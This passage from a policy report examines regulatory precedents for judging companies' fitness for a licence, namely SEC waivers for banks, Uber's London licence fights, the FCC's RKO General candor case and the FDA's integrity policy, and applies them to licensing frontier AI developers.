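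The majority found good cause, on condition that the bank comply with its plea agreement, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants WKSI Waiver (with Lofchie Comment)*. White had explained in the March speech that SEC staff ask whether the company can carry on the particular activity responsibly and lawfully from now on, according to LexBlog's *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers* (2015). Staff refuse a waiver where the misconduct warrants it, whatever the company's size. White saw disqualification as a way to protect investors and thought punishment belonged in the enforcement case. The SEC had granted seven waivers to well-known issuers since January 2014 and denied four, according to Akin Gump's *WKSI Waivers*.

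Both commissioners were therefore asking about future conduct. Under White's test, a bank could still argue that its traders' dishonesty is weak evidence about the staff who prepare its accounts. That argument would be fair for a single episode on one trading desk, but it is less persuasive for a scheme that ran for years across several offices at a bank that had already needed two waivers.

The SEC never decided whether Deutsche Bank should also lose access to private sales under Rule 506. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had issued an order against the bank for fraudulent conduct, which would normally trigger disqualification. But the rule makes an exception if the agency that issues the order advises against disqualification, and the CFTC wrote into its order that disqualification "should not arise as a consequence". Stein called this a loophole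 and said it was unclear what analysis the decision was based on. A frontier license that depended on other agencies' findings would have the same weakness, because a developer could negotiate away the consequence with an agency that had no responsibility for licensing.

Less than three weeks later, the SEC granted further waivers to UBS, Barclays, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and RBS in connection with guilty pleas. Stein (2015) recorded in *Dissenting Statement Regarding Certain Waivers Granted by the Commission* that all five kept their status as well-known issuers. International Business Times counted twelve waivers among the banks and their subsidiaries and more than $5.7 billion in fines.

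### Who received the waivers

Velikonja's 2015 study, *Waiving Disqualification*, covered the 201 waivers of the bad-actor and well-known-issuer disqualifications granted from July 2003 to December 2014. Large financial firms received almost 82 percent of them, although they made up less than 4 percent of all defendants in SEC enforcement actions. Velikonja defined these firms as broker-dealers or investment advisers with more than 1,000 employees and a publicly traded parent.

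Knight, who worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the study had no data on how many waivers companies had requested. If large firms made 82 percent of the requests, their share of the waivers would not be evidence of favoritism. Stein found that all twelve well-known issuer waivers since August 2013 went to large financial institutions, but this is unsurprising because only very large companies can be well-known issuers.

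This objection weakens the 82 percent figure but does not fully rebut the study. Velikonja also found that financial firms with publicly traded parents almost always received a waiver when disqualified, a comparison that does not depend on who applied. This finding does not show whether those firms deserved their waivers. Velikonja complains that the waiver orders give too little detail to show how closely officials examined the firms' controls.

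Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) later found a similar gap between large and small firms. Its analysis, carried out with Velikonja, counted 565 SEC settlements since 2008 that put companies out of business or disqualified them from trading privileges, and nearly all involved smaller firms. Some of the gap may reflect the offenses, since a small company that exists to defraud people has no honest business to preserve. J.W. Verret, a law professor, told Roll Call that a waiver is appropriate when a small group misbehaved in a company that had controls to prevent it, a standard Deutsche Bank would have struggled to meet.

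The 2018 waivers for Elon Musk's companies are hard to defend as predictions of future conduct. Musk settled SEC charges over his statements about a possible acquisition of Tesla, and the settlement triggered disqualification for Tesla and three private companies he controlled: SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company. The SEC's staff promptly granted waivers to all four, although Musk still controlled the private companies. In their requests, the private companies acknowledged taking no remedial action and Tesla listed only steps that the settlement required, Velikonja told Congress.

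### Changes in waiver policy since 2015

The main change since then has been in how the SEC votes on waivers. In 2019 its chairman, Jay Clayton, had commissioners vote on a settlement and the waiver it made necessary at the same time. Acting Chair Allison Herren Lee ended this in 2021, saying that a waiver "is not the default position under the law", as InvestmentNews' *Wall Street gets shorter SEC leash* reported. Commissioners Peirce and Roisman disagreed, arguing that the two decisions were interrelated.

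On 26 September 2025, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins restored joint consideration of settlement offers and waiver requests. If the commissioners accept a settlement but refuse the waiver, staff must tell the company promptly, and it has a short period to respond (WilmerHale 2025). This lets the company learn all the consequences of settling before it commits. It also lets the company make its cooperation depend on the waiver, a condition that has nothing to do with whether it will offend again.

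In October 2025 SIFMA (2025), a securities industry trade association, asked the SEC to go further and adopt new rules on waivers. In routine cases that involve no intentional fraud, American felony conviction or certain industry bars, a company would receive its waiver automatically unless the SEC objected within ten business days, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Reform Waiver Process for Disqualifications*. The SEC would then have to justify refusing a waiver, instead of the company having to justify receiving one, as it does now. Another proposed change would limit the loss of well-known issuer status to the party named in the action. Deutsche Bank would apparently have needed no waiver under that rule, because the conviction was its subsidiary's.

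Reformers in Congress have instead sought tighter controls on waivers. *The Bad Actor Disqualification Act* (2015), from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, called for public comment on waiver requests and a public record of every request and denial. A 2019 draft would have required the commissioners to vote after a public hearing and barred them from considering the direct cost to the disqualified company. Winters (2026), in *Reframing the SEC's Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process To Protect the Public Interest*, argues that the SEC should decide each waiver independently on its merits, and objects that it tends to grant waivers to large repeat offenders as it announces their settlements.

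### How well a record predicts conduct

Disqualification makes sense only if offenders are more likely than others to offend again. Velikonja told Congress that repeat offending is common among securities violators and that an earlier enforcement action is a solid predictor of later misconduct. The best-known research concerns individuals. She cites *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, as evidence that some large firms are much more likely than others to hire advisers whom another firm has dismissed. The paper lists Oppenheimer, Wells Fargo, UBS and Morgan Stanley among the firms where more than 10 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct.

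Individual brokers can also lose their livelihoods, because FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, can bar them from the industry. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, finds that FINRA has prioritized bars for overt dishonesty and harm to investors in its disciplinary cases. These offenses seem the most likely to reflect a person's character.

A company's record is harder to interpret, partly because companies vary so much in size. The median advisory firm has 10 registered advisers and the largest has more than 30,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one adviser in 1,000 commits an offense each year at every firm. The median firm would have an offense about once a century, while the largest would have about 30 a year. The largest firm's record would look much worse, even though its advisers were just as honest. Two commissioners opposed a waiver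 for Oppenheimer in 2015 by citing more than thirty regulatory actions, but that count was weak evidence without some allowance for how much business the firm did.

A person's record also stays with the person, while a company can replace the managers responsible and keep its name, or keep the managers and reorganize under a new one. However, a company chooses whom to hire, how to pay them and what to do when they break rules. Egan, Matvos and Seru found differences in hiring that suggest these choices matter, and a fitness test of the company can examine them. Size may distort an AI developer's record less when the conduct in question is a release decision or a statement to officials, since a few senior people usually make those.

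Knight argues that repeat offenses matter only if they suggest a tendency toward the kind of fraud the disqualification is meant to prevent. That claim is too strong, because a company that keeps breaking different rules may have weak controls everywhere. But an agency that wants to know whether a developer will mislead it should give more weight to earlier false statements than to, say, an employment law dispute.

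### What a bad record would tell an agency

Even a good predictor can leave an agency with a difficult choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of firms will mislead a regulator, and that 50 percent of those firms and 10 percent of the rest have a bad record. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 will mislead the agency, and 50 of them have a bad record. Of the other 900, 90 have a bad record. A firm with a bad record therefore has a 50 in 140 chance of misleading the agency, or about 36 percent, compared with 50 in 860, or about 6 percent, for a firm with a clean record.

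In this example, firms with a bad record are six times as likely to deal dishonestly with the agency, yet almost two thirds of them will be honest. If the agency refused them all, it would exclude 90 honest firms and still license 50 dishonest ones. These numbers are a much stronger argument for inspecting firms with bad records more closely than for refusing them automatically.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a bad record. Suppose the agency counts only proven lies to officials, and finds them in 20 percent of the firms that will mislead it and 1 percent of the rest. The probability that a firm with such a record will mislead the agency rises from the original 36 percent to about 69 percent, but the agency now misses 80 of the 100 dishonest firms. If it instead counts every allegation, and 30 percent of honest firms have attracted one, the probability falls from 36 percent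 to about 16 percent.

No agency could measure these rates for frontier developers. If 10 percent of developers will mislead their regulator, a group of ten would contain one on average. That developer either has a bad record or does not, so the agency would estimate the share of dishonest firms with bad records as either 100 percent or zero. Good behavior would also prove little. If five developers all dealt honestly with the agency for several years, the true rate of dishonesty could still be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or 26 percent with ten developers. Both figures assume that the companies behave independently, which is doubtful when they compete for the same customers and hire one another's staff.

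The agency could use repeat-offense rates from banking, but it would have to assume that AI developers resemble banks in the relevant ways. It would do better to look for specific reasons to expect the applicant to repeat its past conduct, and to explain its reasoning so that the applicant can challenge it.

### Companies too important to refuse

In her dissent on RBS, Stein feared that the SEC had adopted a policy "that some firms are just too big to bar." Bisnow's *Mary Jo White* reported that White answered such suggestions with "a resounding no." The worry is greater for a frontier license. If a government depends on a developer's models, or wants the developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals, the developer may not believe a threat to refuse it a license. It would then have less reason to protect its record.

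In 2009, Bank of America used its importance to win a waiver from the SEC. While negotiating a settlement over what it had told shareholders about its purchase of Merrill Lynch, the bank insisted that it could not operate without a waiver of the well-known-issuer disqualification and refused to settle unless it was assured of one. The bank lost its well-known-issuer status in October 2014, without harm, according to Velikonja, and Citigroup also performed well during three years without it. Regulators therefore have good reason to doubt a company's own forecast of the damage a refusal would cause.

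These examples do not show that an agency could safely refuse a frontier license. Both banks kept their permission to operate and lost only a quicker way of selling securities. Velikonja argues that competitors will serve a disqualified firm's clients as long as the firm is not a monopolist. Rival developers could probably take on much of a refused company's business, but some of the burden would fall on customers who had built products around its models.

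An agency can grant a waiver with conditions instead of refusing it or granting it outright. The SEC's *Statement on Well-Known Seasoned Issuer Waivers* allows for this, and Carlton Fields' *SEC Waivers with Strings Attached* describes a large bank's waiver whose conditions might set a precedent. Roll Call reported that the SEC excused a bank from five years of restricted access to private capital markets but required monitoring of its activities there. Losing well-known issuer status is itself a moderate penalty. Similarly, an AI developer with a poor record could receive a license that requires officials to review each model before release, while developers with better records could release theirs after giving notice.

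Conditions let an important company keep operating, so they are easier to impose and more believable as a threat. But they do little if they only repeat what the company already has to do. Deutsche Bank's waiver, for example, required it to comply with a plea agreement that was already binding.

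## Uber in London and the weight given to reform

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, refused to renew Uber's license in 2017 and again in 2019. Uber later accepted in court that the first refusal was justified, and it did not argue that the second had been wrong when TfL made it. It still won both appeals and kept operating in London throughout. Each court had to decide whether Uber was fit to hold a license on the day of the hearing. By then Uber could cite remediation, meaning changes to people, controls and governance that a firm offers as proof that its record no longer predicts its conduct.

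### The refusal of September 2017

Under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, a company that takes bookings for private hire cars in London needs an operator's license. Transport for London (TfL) must grant one if the applicant is "a fit and proper person" and meets certain other requirements. The license lasts up to five years and can carry conditions. Uber's subsidiary, Uber London Limited, received a five-year license in May 2012. By March 2018, 38 percent of the city's licensed private hire drivers drove for it.

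When Uber's license came up for renewal in 2017, Transport for London (TfL) was still waiting for satisfactory answers to some of its questions. It granted Uber four more months on 26 May and refused a further license on 22 September. TfL's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* lists four grounds: how Uber reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates, obtained their criminal record checks, and explained its Greyball software. The High Court judgment in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) records that TfL's letter to Uber also complained that the company had misled TfL in 2014 about how it took bookings.

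Transport for London (TfL) gave the details in its written argument for the first appeal. In April 2017 the Metropolitan Police complained that Uber had not told them about serious allegations against drivers. Uber replied that, for privacy reasons, it was up to the passenger to go to the police. At TfL's request, Uber then reviewed past complaints against 2,516 drivers and dismissed more than 450 of those drivers. TfL immediately suspended 221 drivers to protect the public.

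The complaints about driver checks were less serious. For a month in 2016, Uber had doctors examine prospective drivers over the internet, although TfL thought doctors could not reliably measure blood pressure and eyesight that way. Uber also sent drivers to an outside firm for criminal record checks, but the firm turned out to rely on Uber to confirm the drivers' identities. Uber did not tell TfL about either arrangement in advance. Helen Chapman, TfL's licensing director, told the court that licensing works better when an operator is "asking permission rather than seeking forgiveness" (Fortune, 2018).

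Greyball showed selected users an altered version of the Uber app. In March 2017 the press reported that Uber had used Greyball abroad to hide from enforcement officers. TfL objected mainly to Uber's explanations, because most of the facts emerged only when officials pressed the company on its earlier answers. The officials learned that Jo Bertram, whom Uber had named as its representative on the license application, had joined an email discussion about using Greyball against regulators in other countries. Uber's witness accepted that a reader could reasonably take the emails to mean she approved. Bertram resigned as a director three weeks before TfL refused the application.

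Accepting a booking without an operator's license is a crime, so it mattered whether Uber's London company or the driver accepted first. In 2014 Uber twice wrote to TfL that the company accepted each booking before passing it to a driver. Two years later, TfL discovered that Uber companies had told an employment tribunal and a Canadian court that the driver accepted first. TfL concluded that the 2014 account was "full, but false in a material respect."

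In its *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), Uber London Limited pointed out that the case against it did not rest on breaches of its operating conditions or the Act's prohibitions. Uber also conceded that the court could consider its affiliates' conduct abroad, so far as this might affect the London business. The first refusal is therefore good authority for counting misleading answers and the conduct of related companies against an applicant, even without a breach of the license.

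### Why reforms made after a refusal counted

An operator that is refused a license has 21 days to appeal to a magistrates' court, which hears the application afresh. The court gives weight to TfL's reasons but decides on the evidence available at the hearing, so it can overturn a refusal that was right when TfL made it. Unlike the Upper Tribunal in FCA cases, the magistrates' court can grant the license itself and set its length and conditions.

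TfL cited an earlier case about three London casinos that had lost their licenses for breaking the gaming laws. While their appeals were pending, new owners bought the companies and replaced the entire management. The judges held that a court must assess fitness at the time of the appeal, though past misconduct always remains relevant. They would ask whether the same people still owned and ran the company, and whether it had the capacity and intention to behave differently. Uber had changed less than the casinos. It had the same owner, and as far as TfL could tell, Bertram was the only senior manager who had left the London company.

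Judging a company's fitness as of the hearing makes sense if the test is meant to predict conduct, because a license covers only the future. But this lets a company put off reform until a regulator refuses it a license, and lose little by waiting.

A company that is refused a license loses even less if it can keep trading. The 1998 Act lets an operator continue until its appeals are over, so Uber operated for nine months after its first refusal and ten months after its second. This protects a company wrongly refused a license, since a business that closes for nine months may never reopen. But it leaves the public exposed to an operator the regulator considers unfit. The FCA avoided this problem with Binance by imposing a restriction that took effect immediately. In ten months a frontier developer could release a new model, and nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make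 it work) are public.

### What Uber offered in 2018

Uber first responded to the refusal with a public campaign that collected almost a million signatures. In January 2018 it was still disputing TfL's complaints. By the hearing that June it had accepted them, and it asked for a license of only 18 months, later reduced to 15. It offered four main kinds of reform:

- **Managers and directors.** Three outside directors joined the London board, including its new chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, a former member of the Bank of England's governing body. The parent company already had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.
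- **Independence from the parent.** A written protocol required other Uber companies to tell the London board promptly about anything that might affect its license. The board could go to TfL without the parent's agreement.
- **Reporting.** Staff had to report suspected breaches internally, and managers had to consider telling TfL. Uber would also report serious allegations to the police and warn TfL before changing how it operated.
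- **Audits.** The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the company's policies and governance, and outside evaluators would go on checking them.

The protocol addressed a failure from 2016, when hackers stole data from more than 2.5 million of the London company's accounts and Uber paid them $100,000. The London company did not find out for about a year.

TfL took no side on whether the court should grant the license, but its barristers questioned Uber's three witnesses about governance. Uber had held two practice exercises to test the protocol. But most of the reforms were only months old, and Chapman said TfL could not yet tell how far they had changed the company's culture.

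On 26 June 2018, Chief Magistrate Emma Arbuthnot ruled that Uber had been unfit when Transport for London (TfL) refused the license and for some months afterwards, but was now fit. She granted a 15-month license so that TfL could "test out the new arrangements." TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) summarizes her conditions, which turned several of Uber's promises into duties. Uber had to keep its arrangements for reporting possible crimes to the police, appoint three outside directors, give 28 days' notice of changes to its operating model, and produce an independently verified report on its compliance every six months.

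A group representing London's black-cab drivers challenged the ruling, arguing that the judge had granted a "probationary" license that the law did not recognize. All sides agreed that she had no power to license a company on a lower standard while waiting to see whether it became fit. Burnett and Supperstone held that she had not done so, because she had found Uber fit before considering how long the license should last. An applicant must therefore pass the whole test to receive even a short license. The distinction is a fine one, however, because the judge needed 15 months of results to be sure that the reforms would last. She could account for that doubt in the length of the license, but not in a yes-or-no finding of fitness.

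### The failures that followed

Uber's barrister told the court in 2018 that three TfL inspections since the refusal showed a "perfect record of compliance", according to the Associated Press (2018). About two months after the ruling, unauthorized drivers began to exploit a weakness in the app that let them put their own photographs on the accounts of real Uber drivers, so a passenger who checked the driver's face against the app saw a match. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people carried passengers on 14,788 trips this way.

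In September 2019, TfL extended Uber's license by only two months. Florence Eshalomi, who chaired the London Assembly's transport committee, called this "a non-decision" in the Assembly's *Uber Licence extension* (2019). On 25 November, TfL refused to renew the license. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) credits Uber with better leadership and openness with officials, but describes "a pattern of failures". All the trips with false photographs were uninsured, and TfL had previously revoked the license of one of the drivers. Dismissed and suspended drivers had also opened new accounts. TfL did not trust Uber to prevent similar failures when changing its app.

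Uber's handling of the photo fraud directly tested the 2018 promises, and the company did badly. *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), a Westminster Magistrates' Court judgment, describes what happened. Uber reported the first case to TfL in November 2018 on a form that did not mention fraud. Its engineers misunderstood the cause and thought they had fixed the problem, and an audit based on their mistake missed 13 drivers. The board learned of the fraud only in March 2019, although its chair thought it should have known in October 2018. In May 2019, Uber gave TfL the impression that it had solved the problem while it was still investigating. Uber had adopted its policy on reporting breaches a year earlier to prevent this kind of delay.

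### How the judge weighed the record in 2020

Deputy Senior District Judge Tanweer Ikram heard the second appeal in September 2020. Uber barely disputed the facts. An association of taxi drivers alleged a cover-up, which the judge rejected. He found that Uber had mishandled the fraud and given TfL a false impression, but through "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead." He added that a finding of bad faith would have been a serious matter. The ruling therefore does not show that reform can outweigh deliberate deceit. The FCA was much harsher on Paywiser, doubting its repairs because the firm appeared to have concealed its trading throughout.

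The judge had better evidence about Uber's reforms than the court had in 2018. Before the second refusal, TfL had hired the consultancy Cognizant, which found that Uber's procedures for changing its software were below standard. Uber rewrote them and paid the accounting firm KPMG to assess the result. KPMG reported in April 2020 that the procedures had improved, and in June that staff were still following them. TfL then had PA Consulting check KPMG's work, and PA agreed that Uber had closed the main gaps. An agency assessing an AI developer could follow the same sequence, with a consultant it chooses identifying the fault and another verifying the fix.

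Recorded breaches of the rules had also fallen, from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. This comparison overstates the company's improvement, because people traveled far less during Britain's first coronavirus lockdown, when the later period fell, and the judge cited no rate per trip.

The judge gave considerable weight to the attitude of Uber's witnesses, who admitted the failures and showed what he called "real insight". This was weaker evidence than the consultants' reports, because Uber had also told the court in 2018 that its contrition was genuine, and the photo fraud followed within months. He did say that neither insight nor words were enough alone. He described the board's interventions as "critical in my decision", citing its September 2018 order to immediately suspend any driver suspected of fraud.

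Uber's criminal record did not decide the case either. Courts had convicted the company in 2014 and again in 2019 of letting drivers carry passengers without proper insurance. TfL called the second conviction a strong indicator of unfitness. The judge agreed that the conviction was serious but noted that TfL had known about it when granting the two-month license. An agency that renews a license despite a known offense will find it harder to rely on that offense later.

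Chapman still thought it too early to be confident, since Uber had introduced some of the changes only in March. The judge preferred the consultants' conclusions. He said some breaches are serious enough to prove unfitness on their own, but he did not count Uber's among them. The test did not require perfection, and Uber's record was improving. On 28 September 2020 he granted an 18-month license with conditions and ordered the company to pay TfL £374,770 in costs.

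The ruling never compares the failures with Uber's 2018 promises one by one. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, object that Uber committed the breaches while on a probationary license. They represented the taxi drivers' association in the case, but their objection has merit. The first court had granted a 15-month license to test the reforms, Uber broke the rules during that period, and the next court granted a longer license of 18 months.

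### Did the threat of refusal work?

There is good evidence that the threat of losing its license changed Uber. After the first refusal, it appointed outside directors, gave its London board the right to go to Transport for London (TfL) alone, and accepted criticisms it had previously resisted. TfL credited its refusal with improving the company's culture and governance, and the Mayor of London (2018) argued that London had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated. Uber said that change had begun earlier, and Deloitte did start work in August 2017, a month before the decision. But Uber was already on a four-month license and facing hard questions from TfL, so the prospect of refusal may also explain some of that early work.

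The later renewals also show that TfL had become more confident in Uber, although they do not show how many breaches Uber committed. TfL granted Uber 30 months in March 2022, without a court's involvement. In September 2024 it granted another 30 months, to March 2027, as TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024) reported. TfL has remained cautious, however. It attached conditions to the 2024 license, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Uber granted fresh operating licence by Transport for London 'with conditions'* (2024), and Uber has not received a full five-year term since its first.

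The opposing view is that refusal was never a credible threat, because a company of Uber's size can fail, reform and keep trading indefinitely. Uber lost its license twice in just over two years but never had to stop operating. Its known penalties in the two appeals were TfL's legal costs of about £800,000, including £425,000 for the first (ITS International, *Uber granted 15-month trial to operate in London*, 2018). The photo fraud also shows that the first refusal did not make Uber careful enough to avoid a second. On this view, the appeal court did for Uber roughly what waivers did for large American banks.

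Two facts suggest that some people took the threat to Uber's license seriously. *Not Fit and Proper* (Meyer, 2019) lists London among Uber's five largest markets, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company's shares rose more than 10 percent at one point before trading opened on the day it won the second appeal. That rise suggests investors had not considered the result certain. The judge said that a business with 45,000 drivers created more risk and needed better controls, and he did not treat Uber's size as a reason for leniency.

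The threat of losing its license seems to have made Uber reform, but too slowly to protect passengers in the meantime. Most of the protection came from the conditions on its licenses and from TfL's scrutiny between decisions. Short license terms made both more effective, because Uber had to reapply every year or two with results that officials could check.

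## RKO General and Ranbaxy: applicants that misled the licensing agency

The judge in Uber's second appeal found that the company had given officials a false impression through optimism, and said that bad faith would have been more serious. Two American agencies have dealt with applicants that did worse than Uber. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, refused to renew RKO General's television license in Boston, and a court upheld the refusal because RKO had withheld facts from the agency. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped reviewing drug applications that relied on a Ranbaxy factory in India, because the company had submitted false test results from it. The FCC treated concealment as evidence of bad character, while the FDA was concerned that it could not judge a drug from data it did not trust.

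### The FCC's case against RKO

American television stations then had to renew their licenses every three years, and a rival company could apply for the same license. RKO, a wholly owned subsidiary of the tire manufacturer General Tire & Rubber, faced rival applicants in Los Angeles, Boston and New York. One complaint was that General Tire often bought from suppliers expecting them to advertise on RKO's stations, a practice known as reciprocal dealing. In 1974 an administrative law judge, who hears evidence for the FCC, found in the Boston case that the companies had done this, but granted the renewal anyway. The FCC had made the other two renewals depend on the Boston case, so all three were still open when General Tire became involved in a larger scandal.

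In December 1975 Community Broadcasting, one of the Boston rivals, asked the FCC to reopen the evidence. It alleged that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts, and that it and RKO had concealed this. RKO replied in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". The SEC had been asking General Tire about its foreign operations since the spring of 1975, and in February 1976 it opened a formal investigation. General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings that month. RKO did not tell the FCC about them until 14 May, four days after General Tire's settlement with the SEC became a court order.

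The settlement required General Tire to investigate itself. In its July 1977 report, the company admitted bribery and fraud abroad and secret cash funds for political contributions at home. It also admitted that RKO had kept incomplete records of its barter deals, which made some of RKO's financial reports to the FCC inaccurate.

In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three licenses. It gave four reasons: the reciprocal dealing, General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting, financial reports that RKO allegedly knew were wrong, and RKO's lack of candor during the Boston case. The FCC considered each reason except General Tire's misconduct sufficient on its own to disqualify RKO. Only the reciprocal dealing had gone through a formal hearing.

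### Why only the lack of candor survived

RKO appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), Judge Mikva rejected most of the FCC's reasoning. He held that reciprocal dealing could not justify the refusal because the law on it had been unclear in the early 1960s, and because the FCC had already ruled in the Los Angeles case that much the same conduct did not count against RKO. The court also doubted that anyone could predict RKO's behavior in 1980 from what it did between 1961 and 1964. The FCC could adopt a stricter standard, but could not apply it to conduct that had ended almost fifteen years earlier. An agency issuing the first frontier licenses would face the same objection if it judged old releases by standards nobody had announced at the time.

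The FCC could not use the financial reports as a ground for denying the license because it had not held a hearing. RKO admitted that the reports were inaccurate but swore that it had not known. The FCC had to hear RKO's witnesses to decide whether RKO was lying, but it had instead dismissed their written statements as "not credible".

The court let the FCC count General Tire's misconduct against RKO, but noted that the agency had not used it as an independent ground for its decision. The court also criticized the FCC for treating corporate owners more leniently than individual ones. If one person had owned RKO, far less misconduct than General Tire's would apparently have been enough to disqualify the station.

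The remaining ground was RKO's lack of candor. FCC rules required an applicant to report, within thirty days, any substantial change in a matter that might affect the decision. A company under SEC investigation can wait for the government to prove its case, but a license applicant must volunteer the relevant facts. RKO argued that its statements in January 1976 were technically correct. The D.C. Circuit held that it did not need to decide whether they were misleading, because RKO had omitted facts it was required to disclose.

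RKO also argued that nobody had shown the FCC was actually misled. The judges answered with a Supreme Court decision from 1946, *FCC v. WOKO*: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." Nor could RKO blame its lawyers, since its executives must have known what the lawyers were filing. It also made no difference whether RKO was protecting its parent or General Tire had kept RKO uninformed, because the FCC lost the information either way. (The FCA later took a similar view of Binance's refusal to answer questions about its group.)

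RKO's best argument was that it had never had a hearing on its candor, and the FCC conceded that it would normally have held one. The court excused the omission by comparing RKO's conduct to contempt committed in front of a judge, who needs no witnesses to know what happened. The FCC likewise only had to compare RKO's earlier filings with General Tire's later admissions. The court added that refusing to renew a license is not a punishment. It set three conditions for acting without a hearing again: the misconduct must take place before the agency itself and be too blatant to deny, the company must actually know what the charge is, and it must have a chance to answer.

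The court sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC because the concealment had occurred in the Boston case. The agency could give the Boston finding any weight, and could even decide that RKO should hold no license anywhere, but it had to explain its decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's appeal in April 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982).

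### How RKO left broadcasting

RKO never regained the FCC's confidence, but it recovered much of the value of its other stations. In 1982 Congress passed a law that let RKO keep the New York station's license by moving the station to New Jersey, and the entertainment company MCA later bought the station. In 1987 an administrative law judge found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licenses. The FCC then approved settlements under which RKO sold stations and shared the money with the rivals who had challenged it. Disney bought the Los Angeles station in 1988, 23 years after the dispute over its license began.

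The Boston case went differently. RKO had agreed to sell the station to two rivals that had merged, on condition that the FCC first found RKO qualified. When the FCC refused, General Tire turned down an offer for the station's remaining assets without the license. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, the FCC may forbid an unfit owner to sell a station so that a wrongdoer does not profit from a government asset. In the later settlements, the FCC gave up that principle to end the litigation.

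A frontier developer could leave in the same way by selling its models to a licensed rival. The public could still use the models, and the owners who had misled the agency would keep most of the money. That may be acceptable if the aim is to put the technology in more trustworthy hands. But it weakens any deterrent effect, since owners would know they could sell if concealment failed.

### Which misconduct counts

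As Brown points out in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, the Communications Act lists character among the qualifications for a license, but it does not define the term. According to the D.C. Circuit (2000), the FCC's early decisions were sometimes inconsistent, and the agency responded with a comprehensive policy. The FCC adopted the policy in December 1985 and published it in January 1986, so people usually call it the 1986 policy.

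Under the policy, the FCC mainly considered misconduct that was relevant to a broadcaster's duties, such as violations of communications law and false statements to the FCC. Outside broadcasting, it would consider fraud against other government bodies, crimes of dishonesty and certain antitrust violations in the communications business, but it generally waited until a court or agency had made a finding. It also counted a parent company's misconduct if the two companies had a close continuing relationship and the same people were active in running both.

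On that test, General Tire's conduct would probably still have been relevant to RKO. The same man chaired both companies and was RKO's chief executive, and the FCC had found that they operated as one. But the 1986 policy also excluded civil consent decrees, and General Tire had signed one with the SEC. An official applying the policy strictly might have had to disregard the settlement, even though the company had admitted the bribery in its own report.

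Critics also thought the policy too narrow because it excluded crimes unrelated to the FCC's work, even murder, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The FCC's chairman, Alfred Sikes, told Representative John Dingell that he did not endorse the policy. He wrote that there was no shortage of law-abiding citizens who wanted to be broadcasters. In May 1990 the FCC changed the policy to make any felony conviction relevant, though not automatically disqualifying. Officials still considered how serious and how recent the felony was, whether managers took part, and what the company had done since.

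Sikes's argument works when many qualified applicants are waiting, but there are only five to ten frontier developers. A narrower nexus also fits the purpose of prediction better. An executive's violent crime is weak evidence of whether the company will file honest safety reports. If a developer lied to export officials about where it sent its chips, a licensing agency would have good reason to worry about its other statements. Requiring a formal finding is harder to defend in full, because it would exclude admissions as clear as General Tire's.

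False statements to the licensing agency itself need no separate nexus, because the applicant's duty to that agency is part of the license. Mikva and his colleagues expected few cases like RKO, but courts later applied the ruling more widely than they intended. The D.C. Circuit (1993) upheld the disqualification of an applicant for lack of candor although the FCC had never formally made candor an issue. An administrative law judge quoted in a 1995 FCC decision cited RKO for the proposition that "truth and candor are always in issue."

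The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) borrowed this reasoning for the South Texas Project, two reactors that Houston Lighting & Power was building. Twelve investigations in two and a half years had found intimidation of quality inspectors and apparent false statements in a safety report. In September 1980 the NRC (1980) ordered its licensing board to decide early whether the company had the character and competence to operate the plant. The NRC reasoned that licensing decisions are largely predictions, and that it could deny a license solely because a company left too much of its responsibility to its contractor or failed to keep itself informed about the construction. It thought it could also deny one for intentional false statements, citing *WOKO*, and perhaps for statements made without regard to the truth. The board nevertheless found the company fit. According to an appeal brief from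 CCANP, a citizens' group that opposed the license, the board concluded that the company had been open with the NRC and had tried, but failed, to keep itself informed. The first reactor received a low-power license in August 1987, and the NRC approved full power in March 1988. The 1980 decision is therefore good authority that character can be a ground for refusing a license, although the NRC did not refuse this one.

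### How the FDA stops reviewing an application

From 1988, investigators found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug makers. Eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. The FDA responded with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), usually called the Application Integrity Policy.

The FDA can invoke the policy when an applicant has submitted fraudulent data, made untrue statements of material fact, or offered bribes, and this raises a significant question about the reliability of its data. Officials then check whether the data in the affected applications are genuine, a process called a validity assessment, and generally stop the scientific review until they have finished. They ordinarily refuse an application that they find contains fraudulent data. The company cannot fix it by submitting better results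 and must file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one. Its chief executive or another senior official must certify that the new application is true.

To restore the FDA's confidence, a company ordinarily has to take four steps:

- cooperate fully with federal investigators;
- identify everyone who was or may have been involved and remove them from authority over matters that the FDA regulates;
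- carry out an internal review with outside consultants, whose reports go to the FDA at the same time as to the company;
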